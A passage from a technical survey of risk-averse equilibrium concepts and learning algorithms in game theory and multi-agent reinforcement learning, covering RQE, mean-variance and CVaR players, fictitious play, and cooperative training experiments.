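A player's own randomising can reasonably count as risk because somebody may have to prepare before the result is known. Crawford cites work by David Kreps and Evan Porteus on people who maximise expected utility but must make another decision before they learn the outcome of a gamble. If an analyst leaves that other decision out of the model, these people appear to dislike randomising. A factory that has to order materials before its purchasing agent tosses a coin is in this position, even if the agent doesn't care about the coin.

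Dynamic consistency, the requirement that players stick to their plans, counts against objectives that reward mixing, such as averaging first, but doesn't help us choose between the other two views. Crawford describes an argument by Jerry Green that people who like randomising can be exploited. Such a person would pay for a coin toss between two options, and once the coin lands she has a single option again and would pay for another toss. A series of these trades can leave her with a distribution dominated by the one she started with. A player who dislikes randomising picks one action and has no reason to reconsider, and a player who ignores her own coin is equally content before and after the toss. Crawford also cites Mark Machina, who questions whether consistency should be imposed at all on decisions made close together.

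Consistency is also harder to achieve over several steps, because a mean-variance agent can abandon its plan even if it never randomises. *Dynamic consistency in games without expected utility* looks for conditions on players' preferences under which a strategy stays optimal at every later point in a game.

Whether a trained agent's own randomisation should count toward the variance penalty depends on why its designer added the penalty. If the designer wants returns to be predictable across episodes, it should count, because it makes returns less predictable. The software will carry out whatever action it draws, so it can't change its choice after the draw. The designer then has to accept that some games have no equilibrium. If the penalty is meant to make the agent careful about what others might do, the agent's own randomisation is irrelevant to it.

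### Risk-averse quantal response equilibrium

In *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics*, Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2025) do not count a player's own randomization as a risk to that player. They seek an equilibrium that exists and can be computed efficiently in every finite game. No efficient method is known for computing Nash equilibria in all such games. Their **risk-averse quantal response equilibrium** (RQE) combines risk aversion with *bounded rationality*, the tendency to choose good actions more often than bad ones without always choosing the best.

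Each player minimises a cost with three terms:

cost = max over p of [−(her expected payoff if the others play p) − (1/τ) D(p, π)] + εν(her strategy)

Here π is the other players' actual strategy. The terms do the following:

- **The expected payoff** uses p instead of π. An imaginary adversary chooses p to make the player's result as bad as possible.
- **The penalty D** limits the adversary by charging it for moving p away from π. A larger τ makes this cheaper, so the player prepares for worse behaviour. As τ approaches zero, p stays at π and the player becomes risk-neutral.
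- **The regulariser ν** makes her choices less than perfectly sharp, to a degree set by ε. A common choice is negative entropy, the sum of each probability times its logarithm, which is lowest when she chooses all actions equally often. For a risk-neutral player with ε = 0.5, an action worth 1 more than another is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely.

The stag hunt shows how the adversary works. Hunting the stag yields 4 if the partner joins in and 0 otherwise, while hunting a hare yields 3. Suppose the partner hunts the stag 90% of the time, τ = 0.5, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The adversary lowers the partner's probability of hunting the stag to 55%, which reduces the expected payoff to 2.20. Adding the adversary's penalty of 0.82 gives 3.01, so the stag is barely better than the hare. This value is exactly the entropic certainty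 equivalent with α = 0.5. Other penalties correspond to other measures of risk.

A risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE) always exists because each player's cost is convex in her own strategy, so a mixture of strategies never has a higher cost than the weighted average of their costs. An equilibrium exists even when players are fully rational, but the known guarantee that it can be computed efficiently assumes bounded rationality.

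To obtain that guarantee, Mazumdar and colleagues treat each player's adversary as another player, which turns a game with n players into one with 2n. They look for a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a joint distribution over strategies from which no player would gain by committing to a fixed strategy before the draw. Simple learning algorithms find such distributions efficiently. Under a condition on the parameters, the players' average strategies under such a distribution form an equilibrium of the enlarged game in which the players act independently. This does not hold in most games.

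The proof relies on a player and her adversary having opposite interests. When we add their costs, the payoffs and the penalty D cancel, leaving only regularisers. Averaging the strategies can't lower any individual cost, and because the remaining regularisers are convex, it can't raise a suitably weighted sum of the costs. Every cost must therefore stay the same, so the averages are an equilibrium of the enlarged game. The original players' strategies in that equilibrium form an RQE.

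For two players, the condition is

ε₁ε₂ ≥ 1/(τ₁τ₂)

This holds for entropic risk if the regulariser is a log barrier, which is minus the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities. If the regulariser is negative entropy, D has to be the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, with p and π swapped. The proof doesn't cover entropic risk with negative entropy, because negative entropy isn't curved enough near zero.

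The condition's main attraction is that it doesn't involve the payoffs or the number of actions. But ε is measured in units of payoff, so the condition can require a lot of noise. Suppose two players are as risk-averse as Forethought's AI, with τ = 0.01 per dollar. If they have the same ε, it must be at least 100 dollars. With negative entropy, an action worth 10 dollars more than another is then only about 1.1 times as likely to be chosen, so in a game for small sums the players choose almost at random. They can choose precisely if τ is much higher, but then they prepare for something close to the worst case. With more than two players, each player's ε must be at least the sum of 1/τ over all the others, so ten identical players need nine times as much noise as two. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so an RQE outside this range could still be easy to find in a particular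 game.

Mazumdar and colleagues compared RQE with people's average choices in 13 laboratory games, all variants of matching pennies. In one game, the row player chooses between an action that pays 200 or 160 and another that pays 370 or 10. For each game, they found values of τ and ε that satisfy the condition and reproduce average play to within 1%. This close fit is limited evidence for the model because average play in a two-by-two game consists of only two numbers, while the model has four adjustable parameters, a τ and an ε for each player. The comparison does show that the tractable range is wide enough to include human behaviour. Testing whether the model predicts play would require fitting the parameters on some games and applying them to others.

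Besides adding noise, RQE differs from a variance penalty in how it measures risk. Mazumdar and colleagues mainly study the version that averages over the player's own actions before measuring risk. They also require that better payoffs never worsen the measure of risk, which rules out mean minus variance.

The adversary helps to explain why. Suppose D is the average squared relative change in the probabilities, with a weight of 1/(4λ) in place of 1/τ, and the adversary may choose any weights that add up to 1, including negative ones. The player's score is then exactly the mean minus λ times the variance. The adversary multiplies the probability of each payoff x by

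1 − 2λ(x − μ)

where μ is the mean. This factor is negative for any payoff more than 1/(2λ) above the mean, the same point beyond which a better outcome lowers a mean-variance score. Mazumdar and colleagues' adversaries have to choose real probabilities, so the fault can't occur.

In games with many steps, the objective applies one measure of risk to the other players' actions and another to the environment, working backwards from the last step. The players' plans stay optimal as the episode unfolds, but the objective does not measure the spread of the whole return.

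### Least variance for a given payoff

Two groups of researchers have used the name "risk-averse equilibrium" for different equilibrium concepts. Slumbers and colleagues use it for the equilibrium of their variant of averaging first, in which only the opponents' choices create risk. They also require each player to give every action at least a small probability, so all players must allow for rare mistakes by the others.

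A player's variance is then

Σ σₐσ_b c_ab

where σₐ is the probability of her action a, and c_ab is the covariance between the payoffs of actions a and b as the opponents' actions vary. This is the formula for the variance of an investment portfolio, with probabilities in place of shares of the money. Since it is convex in her probabilities, her score is concave, and Kakutani's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in every finite game, as it does for averaging first.

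Slumbers and colleagues also show that a player can get the expected payoff she wants with the least possible variance by setting the risk-aversion coefficient correctly. They acknowledge that the right coefficient is hard to know before training. In coordination games with 100 and 500 actions, their equilibria matched the expected payoffs of several risk-neutral alternatives at a lower variance. But the comparison used their own measure of variance, which the alternatives don't try to reduce.

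Their most striking result comes from a driving simulation based on the two cars stuck behind slow tractors. They trained pairs of cars with different methods and tested each pair in 50 episodes, averaging over five training runs:

| Training method | Crashes | Arrivals | Mean reward | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 38.5 | 11.5 | 0.97 | 1.53 |
| Towards a Nash equilibrium | 39.5 | 10.5 | 0.85 | 1.51 |
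| Towards a quantal response equilibrium | 43.0 | 7.0 | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| Towards their risk-averse equilibrium | 5.5 | 46.0 | 4.36 | 0.33 |

The risk-averse cars crashed a seventh as often as those of the best alternative, self-play. They waited until the oncoming lane was clear before overtaking, whereas the Nash cars pulled out immediately. (Crashes and arrivals add up to 50 for every other method but to 51.5 for this one, so one of its figures may be slightly wrong.)

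The cautious cars also earned a much higher average reward, which suggests that the other methods failed at their own objective. In the two-by-two version of the game, risk-neutral drivers have a mixed equilibrium in which each overtakes 23% of the time, so both overtake 5% of the time. They also have equilibria in which only one car overtakes. The other methods crashed in nearly 80% of episodes, which is unlike any of these equilibria. The sevenfold fall in crashes may therefore be due more to the penalty helping training avoid a bad outcome than to a difference between risk-averse and risk-neutral equilibria. Training also penalized the variance of each step's reward, following Zhang and colleagues, rather than the variance that defines the equilibrium.

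This concept no longer accurately measures the risk in a single play, and, as Slumbers and colleagues note, it still penalises outcomes that are better than expected.

### The best chance of the highest payoff

In *Risk-Averse Equilibrium for Games*, a player chooses the action most likely to give her the highest payoff in a single round. The paper argues that a small firm with money for only one attempt to enter a market shouldn't rely on averages that emerge only over many attempts.

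To find an equilibrium, we replace each payoff with the probability that the action does at least as well as the player's other actions, given what the opponents do. The result is an ordinary game whose payoffs are probabilities of winning, so Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. One of the paper's examples has the following payoffs, rounded to the centre of each narrow range. Both players' payoffs have the distribution shown, but the draws are independent:

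| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2 (60%) or 7 (40%) | 3 |
| **Down** | 1 (60%) or 6 (40%) | 2 (70%) or 12 (30%) |

Risk-neutral players have pure equilibria at (up, left), with a mean payoff of 4 each, and at (down, right), with a mean payoff of 5 each. The equilibrium changes if each player instead chooses the action more likely to give the higher payoff. Up then beats down with probability 0.76 if the column player chooses left and 0.70 if he chooses right. Right beats left for the column player with probability 0.60 or 0.72, depending on the row player's choice. The only equilibrium is therefore (up, right), where both players get about 3.

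The paper also considers players who commit to one action for several rounds and compare total payoffs. In this example, two rounds are enough to restore the ordinary pure equilibria. If the column player chooses right, up yields about 6 over two rounds. Down yields more unless it yields 2 both times, which has a probability of 0.49, so down is now narrowly the better choice.

Calling this concept risk-averse is questionable, because it ignores how much a player wins or loses. The earlier option that pays 10 dollars but also costs 1,000 with probability 0.001 beats a sure 7 dollars 99.9% of the time, so this player takes it, and would do so even if the possible loss were a million. A mean-variance player with λ = 0.004 prefers the sure 7. The concept guarantees an equilibrium by giving up protection against rare disasters, which is often the reason for wanting risk aversion.

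### Changing the payoffs

Entropic risk restores equilibrium without exempting a player's own coin, because replacing each payoff x with its utility, 1 − e^(−αx), gives an ordinary game. If a cell's payoff is random, its average utility takes its place. With α = 2, which corresponds to λ = 1, Crawford's game becomes:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0.86, −6.39 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0.98, −53.60 |

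The row player is indifferent when left has probability 0.98/(0.86 + 0.98) ≈ 0.53. The column player is indifferent when up has probability 53.60/(6.39 + 53.60) ≈ 0.89. Losing 2 is more than eight times as bad for him as losing 1, so he is willing to choose right only if the row player rarely chooses down.

These players count all randomness, including their own, but they are indifferent between taking either of two actions they like equally and tossing a coin to choose one. Their evaluation doesn't change once the coin lands, so whether a player's own randomization should count has no effect on what they do.

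The concepts make clearly different predictions for Crawford's game:

| Concept | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, risk-neutral | 67% | 67% |
| Equilibrium in beliefs, λ = 1 | 82% | 42% |
| RQE with entropic risk and a log barrier, τ = 2, ε = 0.5 | 56% | 62% |
| Least variance for a given payoff, λ = 1 | 67% | 67% |
| Best chance of the highest payoff | 50% | 50% |
| Nash equilibrium with exponential utility, α = 2 | 89% | 53% |

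The RQE in the table only just meets the condition for tractability, and its noise pulls both players towards 50%.

The entropic approach drops the variance penalty, so it doesn't suit a designer who dislikes large gains as much as large losses. Computing an equilibrium is also as hard as in any other game. A weakness of the approach as a description of people is that it assumes the independence axiom. Crawford reviews three experiments from the late 1980s that found strong evidence against that axiom, with violations split about equally between people who liked randomising and people who disliked it.

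## Learning among risk-averse players

Agents that don't start at an equilibrium usually try to reach one by playing repeatedly and adjusting to the results. Whether they converge depends on how they score their actions, how many actions they have and what they can observe.

### Best responses to observed frequencies

In **fictitious play**, each player records how often her opponent has chosen each action, treats those frequencies as his mixed strategy, and plays a best response to them. She doesn't need to know his payoffs. If both players maximise expected payoffs, the frequencies converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and, apart from degenerate cases, in two-player games where one player has only two actions. In larger games, the frequencies may cycle forever. Lloyd Shapley showed this in 1963 with an example where each player has three actions.

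Liang and colleagues keep fictitious play's counting of past actions, but each player uses a risk measure to score each of her actions separately. In Crawford's game with λ = 1, neither player is willing to randomise, so there is no mean-variance Nash equilibrium. Fictitious play only requires the players to choose pure actions. The row player chooses up whenever the frequency of left is above 0.423, and the column player chooses left whenever the frequency of up is below 0.816. Both players keep switching between pure actions, and the frequencies spiral in towards these two numbers, which are the equilibrium in beliefs.

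### The single-crossing condition

Suppose a player chooses between up and down, and her opponent plays left with probability q. The *advantage* of up is its score minus the score of down. This advantage meets the **single-crossing condition** if it has opposite signs at q = 0 and q = 1 and changes sign only once in between. The condition allows the advantage to be zero over a whole interval, and holds strictly if the advantage is zero at only one point.

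A best response depends only on the sign of the advantage. A player whose advantage crosses zero once, at r, therefore has the same best responses as a risk-neutral player with threshold r in some other game. If both players meet the strict condition, fictitious play follows the same path as in that risk-neutral game, so the classical proof of convergence applies unchanged.

Mean minus variance meets the condition whenever the player prefers a different action against each of her opponent's pure actions. If up pays a against left and b against right, and down pays c and d, the advantage of up is

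(b − d) + (a − b − c + d)q − λ[(a − b)² − (c − d)²]q(1 − q)

This equals b − d at q = 0 and a − c at q = 1. It is at most quadratic in q, so it crosses zero at most twice. If it crossed twice between 0 and 1, it would have the same sign at both ends. So if the signs at the ends are opposite, it crosses exactly once, whatever the value of λ.

Entropic risk also meets the strict condition, but CVaR can produce ties across a wide range of probabilities. In one example, the first action yields 1 against left and 0 against right, the second yields the reverse, and the player considers only her worst 20% of cases. She is indifferent whenever the probability of left is between 20% and 80%. Play still converges if each player always breaks such ties the same way, but the point it reaches can depend on how they break them.

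### More than one crossing

When a dominated action can be a best response, the advantage may cross zero twice. In the earlier game where bold pays 3 or 7 and safe always pays 1, the advantage of bold at λ = 1 is

2(4r − 1)(2r − 1)

where r is the probability of right. It is negative only when r is between ¼ and ½.

Suppose the row player initially believes that r is 0.4, and the column player initially believes that bold has probability 0.4. The row player chooses safe and the column player chooses right, which raises the row player's estimate of r above ½. The row player then switches to bold, the column player eventually responds with left, and the estimate falls below ½ again. Both beliefs gradually converge to ½, so the players learn an equilibrium in which one of them plays a dominated action half the time. Their scores at this equilibrium are 1 and 0.25, whereas bold and left would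 give them 3 and 1. Experience therefore doesn't correct the problem caused by the variance penalty, although a smaller λ would prevent it.

With semivariance, the advantage can cross zero three times, as in the earlier example with thresholds at about 0.03, 0.17 and 0.80. Liang and colleagues prove that fictitious play still converges in two-by-two games with any finite number of crossings, as long as the advantage changes sign at each one and isn't zero at the ends. Extra crossings can create extra equilibria, and the players' starting beliefs determine which one they reach.

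Their proof represents the two players' beliefs as a point in a square, which the thresholds divide into rectangles. Inside a rectangle, neither player changes her action, so the point moves in a straight line towards one corner. Every patch of points shrinks as it moves, because its points all move towards the same corner. The beliefs therefore can't travel around a closed loop, since the patch inside the loop would have to keep its area. This argument covers continuous adjustment, and a further argument shows that the overshooting in round-by-round play becomes too small to matter.

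### A game where learning never settles

The argument about area needs beliefs that fit in a plane. If one player has three actions, it takes two numbers to describe her play and a third to describe her opponent's. Liang and colleagues found a game of this size in which fictitious play can cycle forever:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 9, 0 | 0, 1 | −3, 3 |
| **Down** | 5, 0 | −1, −2 | 2, −7 |

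The row player maximises her CVaR over the worst 20% of cases, and the column player maximises his expected payoff. He chooses his first action when the frequency of up is below 2/3, his second when it is between 2/3 and 5/7, and his third when it is above 5/7.

While the column player keeps choosing his first action, the row player's belief about him moves in a straight line. Along that line, the advantage of up changes sign three times, so she switches actions repeatedly. For a risk-neutral player, the advantage would be linear and could change sign only once. Her switching makes the frequency of up rise and fall, and the column player changes his action in response. From some starting points, the beliefs return exactly to where they began, and the frequency of up ranges from 45% to 73% over the cycle. Each cycle takes four times as many rounds as the one before, because a new observation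 changes the beliefs less as the record grows.

The game has an equilibrium under this way of scoring, but the players don't reach it from those starting points. The proof, which OpenAI's GPT-6.0 Astra helped construct, is for continuous adjustment and doesn't establish that round-by-round play also cycles.

Learning does converge when one player has two actions and her choice depends only on a single weighted sum of her opponent's action probabilities. Expected payoff and entropic risk both have this property. Her opponent, who has many actions, can then use mean-variance or CVaR, because he has to track only how often she plays one of her two actions. The result doesn't generally cover a two-action player who penalises variance, since her choice depends on squared averages as well as averages.

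Other forms of fictitious play have weaker guarantees. Slumbers and colleagues use a randomised version to compute their risk-averse equilibrium. They prove that if play converges, it converges to such an equilibrium, but they do not prove that play converges.

### Learning from one's own costs

Fictitious play requires a player to see what her opponents do. In *Risk-Averse No-Regret Learning in Online Convex Games*, Wang, Shen and Zavlanos (2022) study players who see only their own costs and who choose quantities rather than actions from a list. Each player tries to minimize her CVaR, which here is an average of her highest costs.

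In each period, every player shifts her quantity slightly in a random direction and holds it there for several plays. She estimates her CVaR from the costs she observes, multiplies it by the direction of the shift and divides by the size of the shift. On average, this gives the slope of her CVaR, which she uses to adjust her quantity to reduce the CVaR. Suppose the shift is 0.1 and the CVaR is 0.83 after a shift up and 0.81 after a shift down. The slope estimate is then either 8.3 or −8.1, and these average to 0.1, the correct slope.

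Such noisy estimates make learning slow. One variant of the algorithm subtracts the previous period's CVaR before multiplying. If the previous CVaR was 0.82, both estimates in the example become 0.1. Another variant reuses the previous period's costs to get a larger sample.

The algorithm's regret compares a player's total CVaR with that of the best fixed quantity, given what the others did. Over T periods, regret grows no faster than about T^(1 − a/4) with high probability, where a is between 0 and 1 and controls how many plays each period contains. Regret per period therefore shrinks towards zero, but even with a close to 1, cutting its bound to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many periods and 100 million times as many plays. The bound also gets worse when CVaR averages over a smaller worst fraction of outcomes, because fewer plays fall within that fraction.

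This is consistent with the proof by Even-Dar and colleagues that a risk-averse learner can't avoid a lasting shortfall. Their learner is scored on the spread of results over its whole history, so changing strategy counts against it. Wang and colleagues instead calculate CVaR separately for each period and add up the values. Because all players keep their strategies fixed while the plays accumulate, this measure covers only randomness in the environment.

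The low-regret guarantee requires costs that are bounded, change smoothly enough and are convex in the player's own quantity. Convexity ensures that a player who keeps adjusting its quantity to lower its cost won't settle at a poor local optimum. If every player has low regret, the record of play resembles a coarse correlated equilibrium, but this doesn't guarantee an equilibrium in which the players choose independently, and their quantities may keep changing.

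In the experiment, two firms sell into a market where the price is 2 minus their total output. Each has a cost per unit of 0.1 plus a random amount between 0 and 1. One firm looks at its worst 50% of cases and the other at its worst 30%. In those cases, the random cost averages 0.75 and 0.85 instead of 0.5. We can use these figures to work out the equilibrium by hand:

| | Output of first firm | Output of second firm | Average profit before fixed costs |
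|---|---|---|---|
| Both risk-neutral | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.218 and 0.218 |
| Worst 50% and worst 30% | 0.417 | 0.317 | 0.278 and 0.211 |

The less cautious firm benefits from its rival's caution, and the two firms' combined profit rises, as it did for Yazar's firms. Over 20 runs, all three versions of the algorithm settled at the same CVaR values. Wang and colleagues compared the outputs with a known equilibrium only in the risk-neutral case, where the algorithm came close to the equilibrium output of 0.467 for each firm.

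### Algorithms for risk-averse quantal response equilibrium

In games with many steps, researchers have proved stronger results for the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE), in which each player guards against an imaginary adversary and chooses with some randomness. They aim to find a *stationary* equilibrium, where each player's policy depends only on the current state. In general games with discounted rewards, even stationary coarse correlated equilibria are intractable to compute.

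*Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2025) extends Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimated values for each state and action. With two players, the table has an entry for each state and pair of actions. The entries for one state form a payoff matrix. The algorithm finds the matrix's RQE and uses its value to update the entries for earlier states.

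This works only if the matrix has a single RQE that changes gradually when the entries change. Zhang and Mazumdar ensure this with a condition called strong monotonicity on the game between the two players and their two adversaries. It implies that if all four keep making small improvements to their own strategies, the strategies they reach from any two starting points get closer together. Like the earlier condition for computing an RQE efficiently, this one depends only on the players' risk aversion τ and noise ε, which a designer can choose, and not on the payoffs.

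Suppose, for example, that both the adversary's penalty and the player's regulariser are half a sum of squares. The condition then requires

ε₁ > 1/(4τ₂) and ε₂ > 1/(4τ₁)

The less risk-averse one player is, the noisier the other has to be. For example, if τ₁ = 5 and τ₂ = 0.5, the first player needs ε₁ above 0.5 and the second needs ε₂ above 0.05.

Q-learning also needs a limit on the discount factor. For a single agent, raising every entry in the table by at most 1 raises the value of a state by at most 1, so errors shrink with each update for any discount factor below 1. In a game, changing the entries can also change what the opponent does, so the value may move by more than 1. If it can move by 1.25, errors are guaranteed to shrink only if the discount factor is below 0.8, which makes a reward five steps away count for less than a third of an immediate one. The actual limit depends on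 how strongly monotone the game is, so designers who want agents to plan further ahead may have to make them noisier.

Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, weaken the condition on the players by giving them different weights. In the example with squares, the two requirements become one:

ε₁ε₂ > 1/(16τ₁τ₂)

With the same values of τ, the right-hand side is 0.025, so ε = 0.2 for both players is now enough. Extra noise from one player compensates for the other having too little.

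The new algorithm also doesn't have to solve a matrix game at every update. Its actor adjusts the policies and its critic adjusts the table, but the actor takes the larger steps. Usually the critic does, as in VPAC and Tamar and Mannor's algorithm. There is only one RQE for a nearly fixed table, so the policies can stay close to it while the table slowly changes. Zhang and Mazumdar prove that the algorithm converges from any starting point and bound its error after a finite number of samples. They also tested a version with neural networks and report more stable learning than with risk-neutral methods in an inspection game, a cooperative grid world and a game of tag.

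The 2025 algorithm makes players averse to risk from both the other player and the environment, while the 2026 version omits environmental risk aversion to simplify the analysis. Both converge in games with arbitrary payoffs because they restrict how players behave rather than what the payoffs can be. They find an equilibrium for risk-averse players whose choices are noisy, which may be far from any Nash equilibrium of the original game.

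### Cooperation with unfamiliar partners

Agents that learn together can rely on each other's habits and then fail with other partners. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this problem to free-riding, where one agent learns to leave the work to its partner. They study games in which agents share a reward but each is penalized for its own effort.

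In one example, two robots push an object towards a target at distance 1. The shared loss is half the squared distance by which they miss, and each robot also loses half the square of its own force. Without risk aversion, each pushes with an average force of ⅓, although 0.4 each would be better for both. At an RQE with entropic risk, the average force is

1 / (3 − τε/2)

for τ below 2/ε. At ε = 1, raising τ from 0 to 1 brings the force up to 0.4. Leaving aside a constant loss from noise, each robot's expected loss falls from 0.111 to 0.100. Beyond τ ≈ 1.7 the robots push so hard that they do worse than risk-neutral ones. Risk aversion helps here because each robot prepares for its partner to do too little. If ε were zero, the partner's force would be certain and τ would make no difference.

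In another example, both players receive a reward of 1 if at least one of them works, and a player who works loses 0.4. With ε = 0.2 and no risk aversion, in one equilibrium one player works about 88% of the time and the other about 20%. Qu and colleagues prove that in symmetric two-player games of this type, large differences in effort disappear once τ is high enough. A player who does little loses a lot if her partner stops working, so a risk-averse player avoids depending on him.

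Their training method, Strategically Risk-Averse Policy Optimization (SRPO), turns the imaginary adversary of RQE into a learned policy that takes the partner's place during training. The comparison method, IPPO, trains each agent with a standard algorithm and no adversary. Both methods used the same number of interactions with the environment. After training, the researchers paired agents from separate runs.

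In a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, the agents share 1 point for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in a pot. Each loses 0.2 points for moving and 2 for a collision. All 30 IPPO runs ended with one agent avoiding work. IPPO agents from different runs did badly together when each left the work to the other. SRPO agents with τ = 10 shared the work, earned more than IPPO agents when playing with their original partners, and did about as well with new ones. Small values of τ didn't remove the free-riding.

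In a game of tag with two chasers, SRPO did slightly worse than IPPO in training but much better with an unfamiliar partner or runner. In a simulated warehouse, the researchers trained teams of four robots and then tested teams of up to ten. IPPO's deliveries fell quickly as collisions increased, while SRPO's declined less.

The last experiment used pairs of Qwen language models that debated school-level mathematics problems. The models had between 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. The table gives the share of problems on which both models ended with the right answer:

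| Model sizes (billions of parameters) | IPPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| 0.5 and 3 | 64.9% | 68.4% |
| 0.5 and 4 | 84.5% | 87.2% |
| 0.6 and 3 | 57.2% | 61.5% |
| 0.6 and 4 | 71.0% | 84.8% |
| 3 and 4 | 70.6% | 73.2% |

SRPO did better in every pairing, by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points. When only one model was right after the first round, SRPO pairs more often ended with both right and less often with both wrong. The Qwen models were also 1.7 to 8.5 points more accurate when they debated a small Llama model that was not trained for the task. The confidence intervals reflect five test runs, so they don't measure how much the gains would vary if the researchers retrained the models.

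These results seem to conflict with the stag hunt of Slumbers and colleagues, where risk aversion almost ended cooperation. The outcomes differ because a lone hunter catches nothing, so a cautious player gathers plants instead, while a cautious cook gets to work because she can still fill the pot if her partner fails. Designers can therefore expect this kind of risk aversion to help when agents can fill in for each other and to hurt when the task needs all of them at once.

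### Variance penalties in games with many steps

SRPO and RQE avoid the variance penalty. A player who uses the penalty in a long game faces two problems, the lack of equilibrium found in games like Crawford's and the time inconsistency that a single mean-variance agent also has. Some special structures remove one or both.

An equilibrium is guaranteed in a team whose members all have the same score, such as the long-run average of the team's reward minus λ times its per-step variance, if each agent controls its own machine and its actions affect only that machine's state. When the other agents' policies are fixed, the score is convex in the long-run frequencies with which the agent visits each state and takes each action. As in a one-shot game, the agent then has a best response that never randomises. There are finitely many combinations of pure stationary policies, and in the one with the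 highest score, no agent can raise the shared score by changing its own policy.

The shared score prevents the endless switching of Crawford's game, because every improvement for one agent is an improvement for all. Since the machines are separate, an agent can play a best response using only its own state. This might not be true if agents could affect each other's machines. Even with both assumptions, agents that improve one at a time can stop at an equilibrium that is not the best one.

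Investors with a variance penalty usually have different scores, but they choose amounts of money instead of probabilities. Spreading money reduces variance, so their scores are concave and they don't need to randomise. Their difficulty is time inconsistency. One solution treats each investor's later selves as additional players, and each self chooses her best action given what her later selves will do.

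Suppose two investors each care about their own final wealth minus a fraction θ of their rival's. In each period, a stock has an average return of m above the interest rate, here zero, and a variance of s², independent of earlier periods. In the last period, wealth so far is a known constant, so it doesn't affect the choice. The investor's best holding is

m/(2λs²) + θ × (rival's holding)

The same reasoning then applies to each earlier period in turn. With m = 5%, s = 20% and λ = 0.0001 per dollar, an investor who ignores her rival always holds $6,250 of stock. If both investors have θ = ½, each holds $12,500, because copying the rival now reduces risk.

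A later self never has a reason to depart from this plan, but the plan scores lower than the best one available with commitment. An investor who could commit at the start would plan to hold less stock after large gains, just as the agent in the coin game plans to refuse a second 10 after winning the first.

Entropic risk removes the conflict between selves altogether. In a game on a graph, players take turns moving a token from point to point and collect a reward at each move, with chance deciding some of the moves. Past rewards don't affect a player's choice under exponential utility, so if the number of moves is fixed, the players can work backwards from the end to find an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Each player needs to know only where the token is and how many moves remain. If players moved at the same time, they might have to randomise, but they would be willing to, since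 exponential utility doesn't penalise a player's own randomising.
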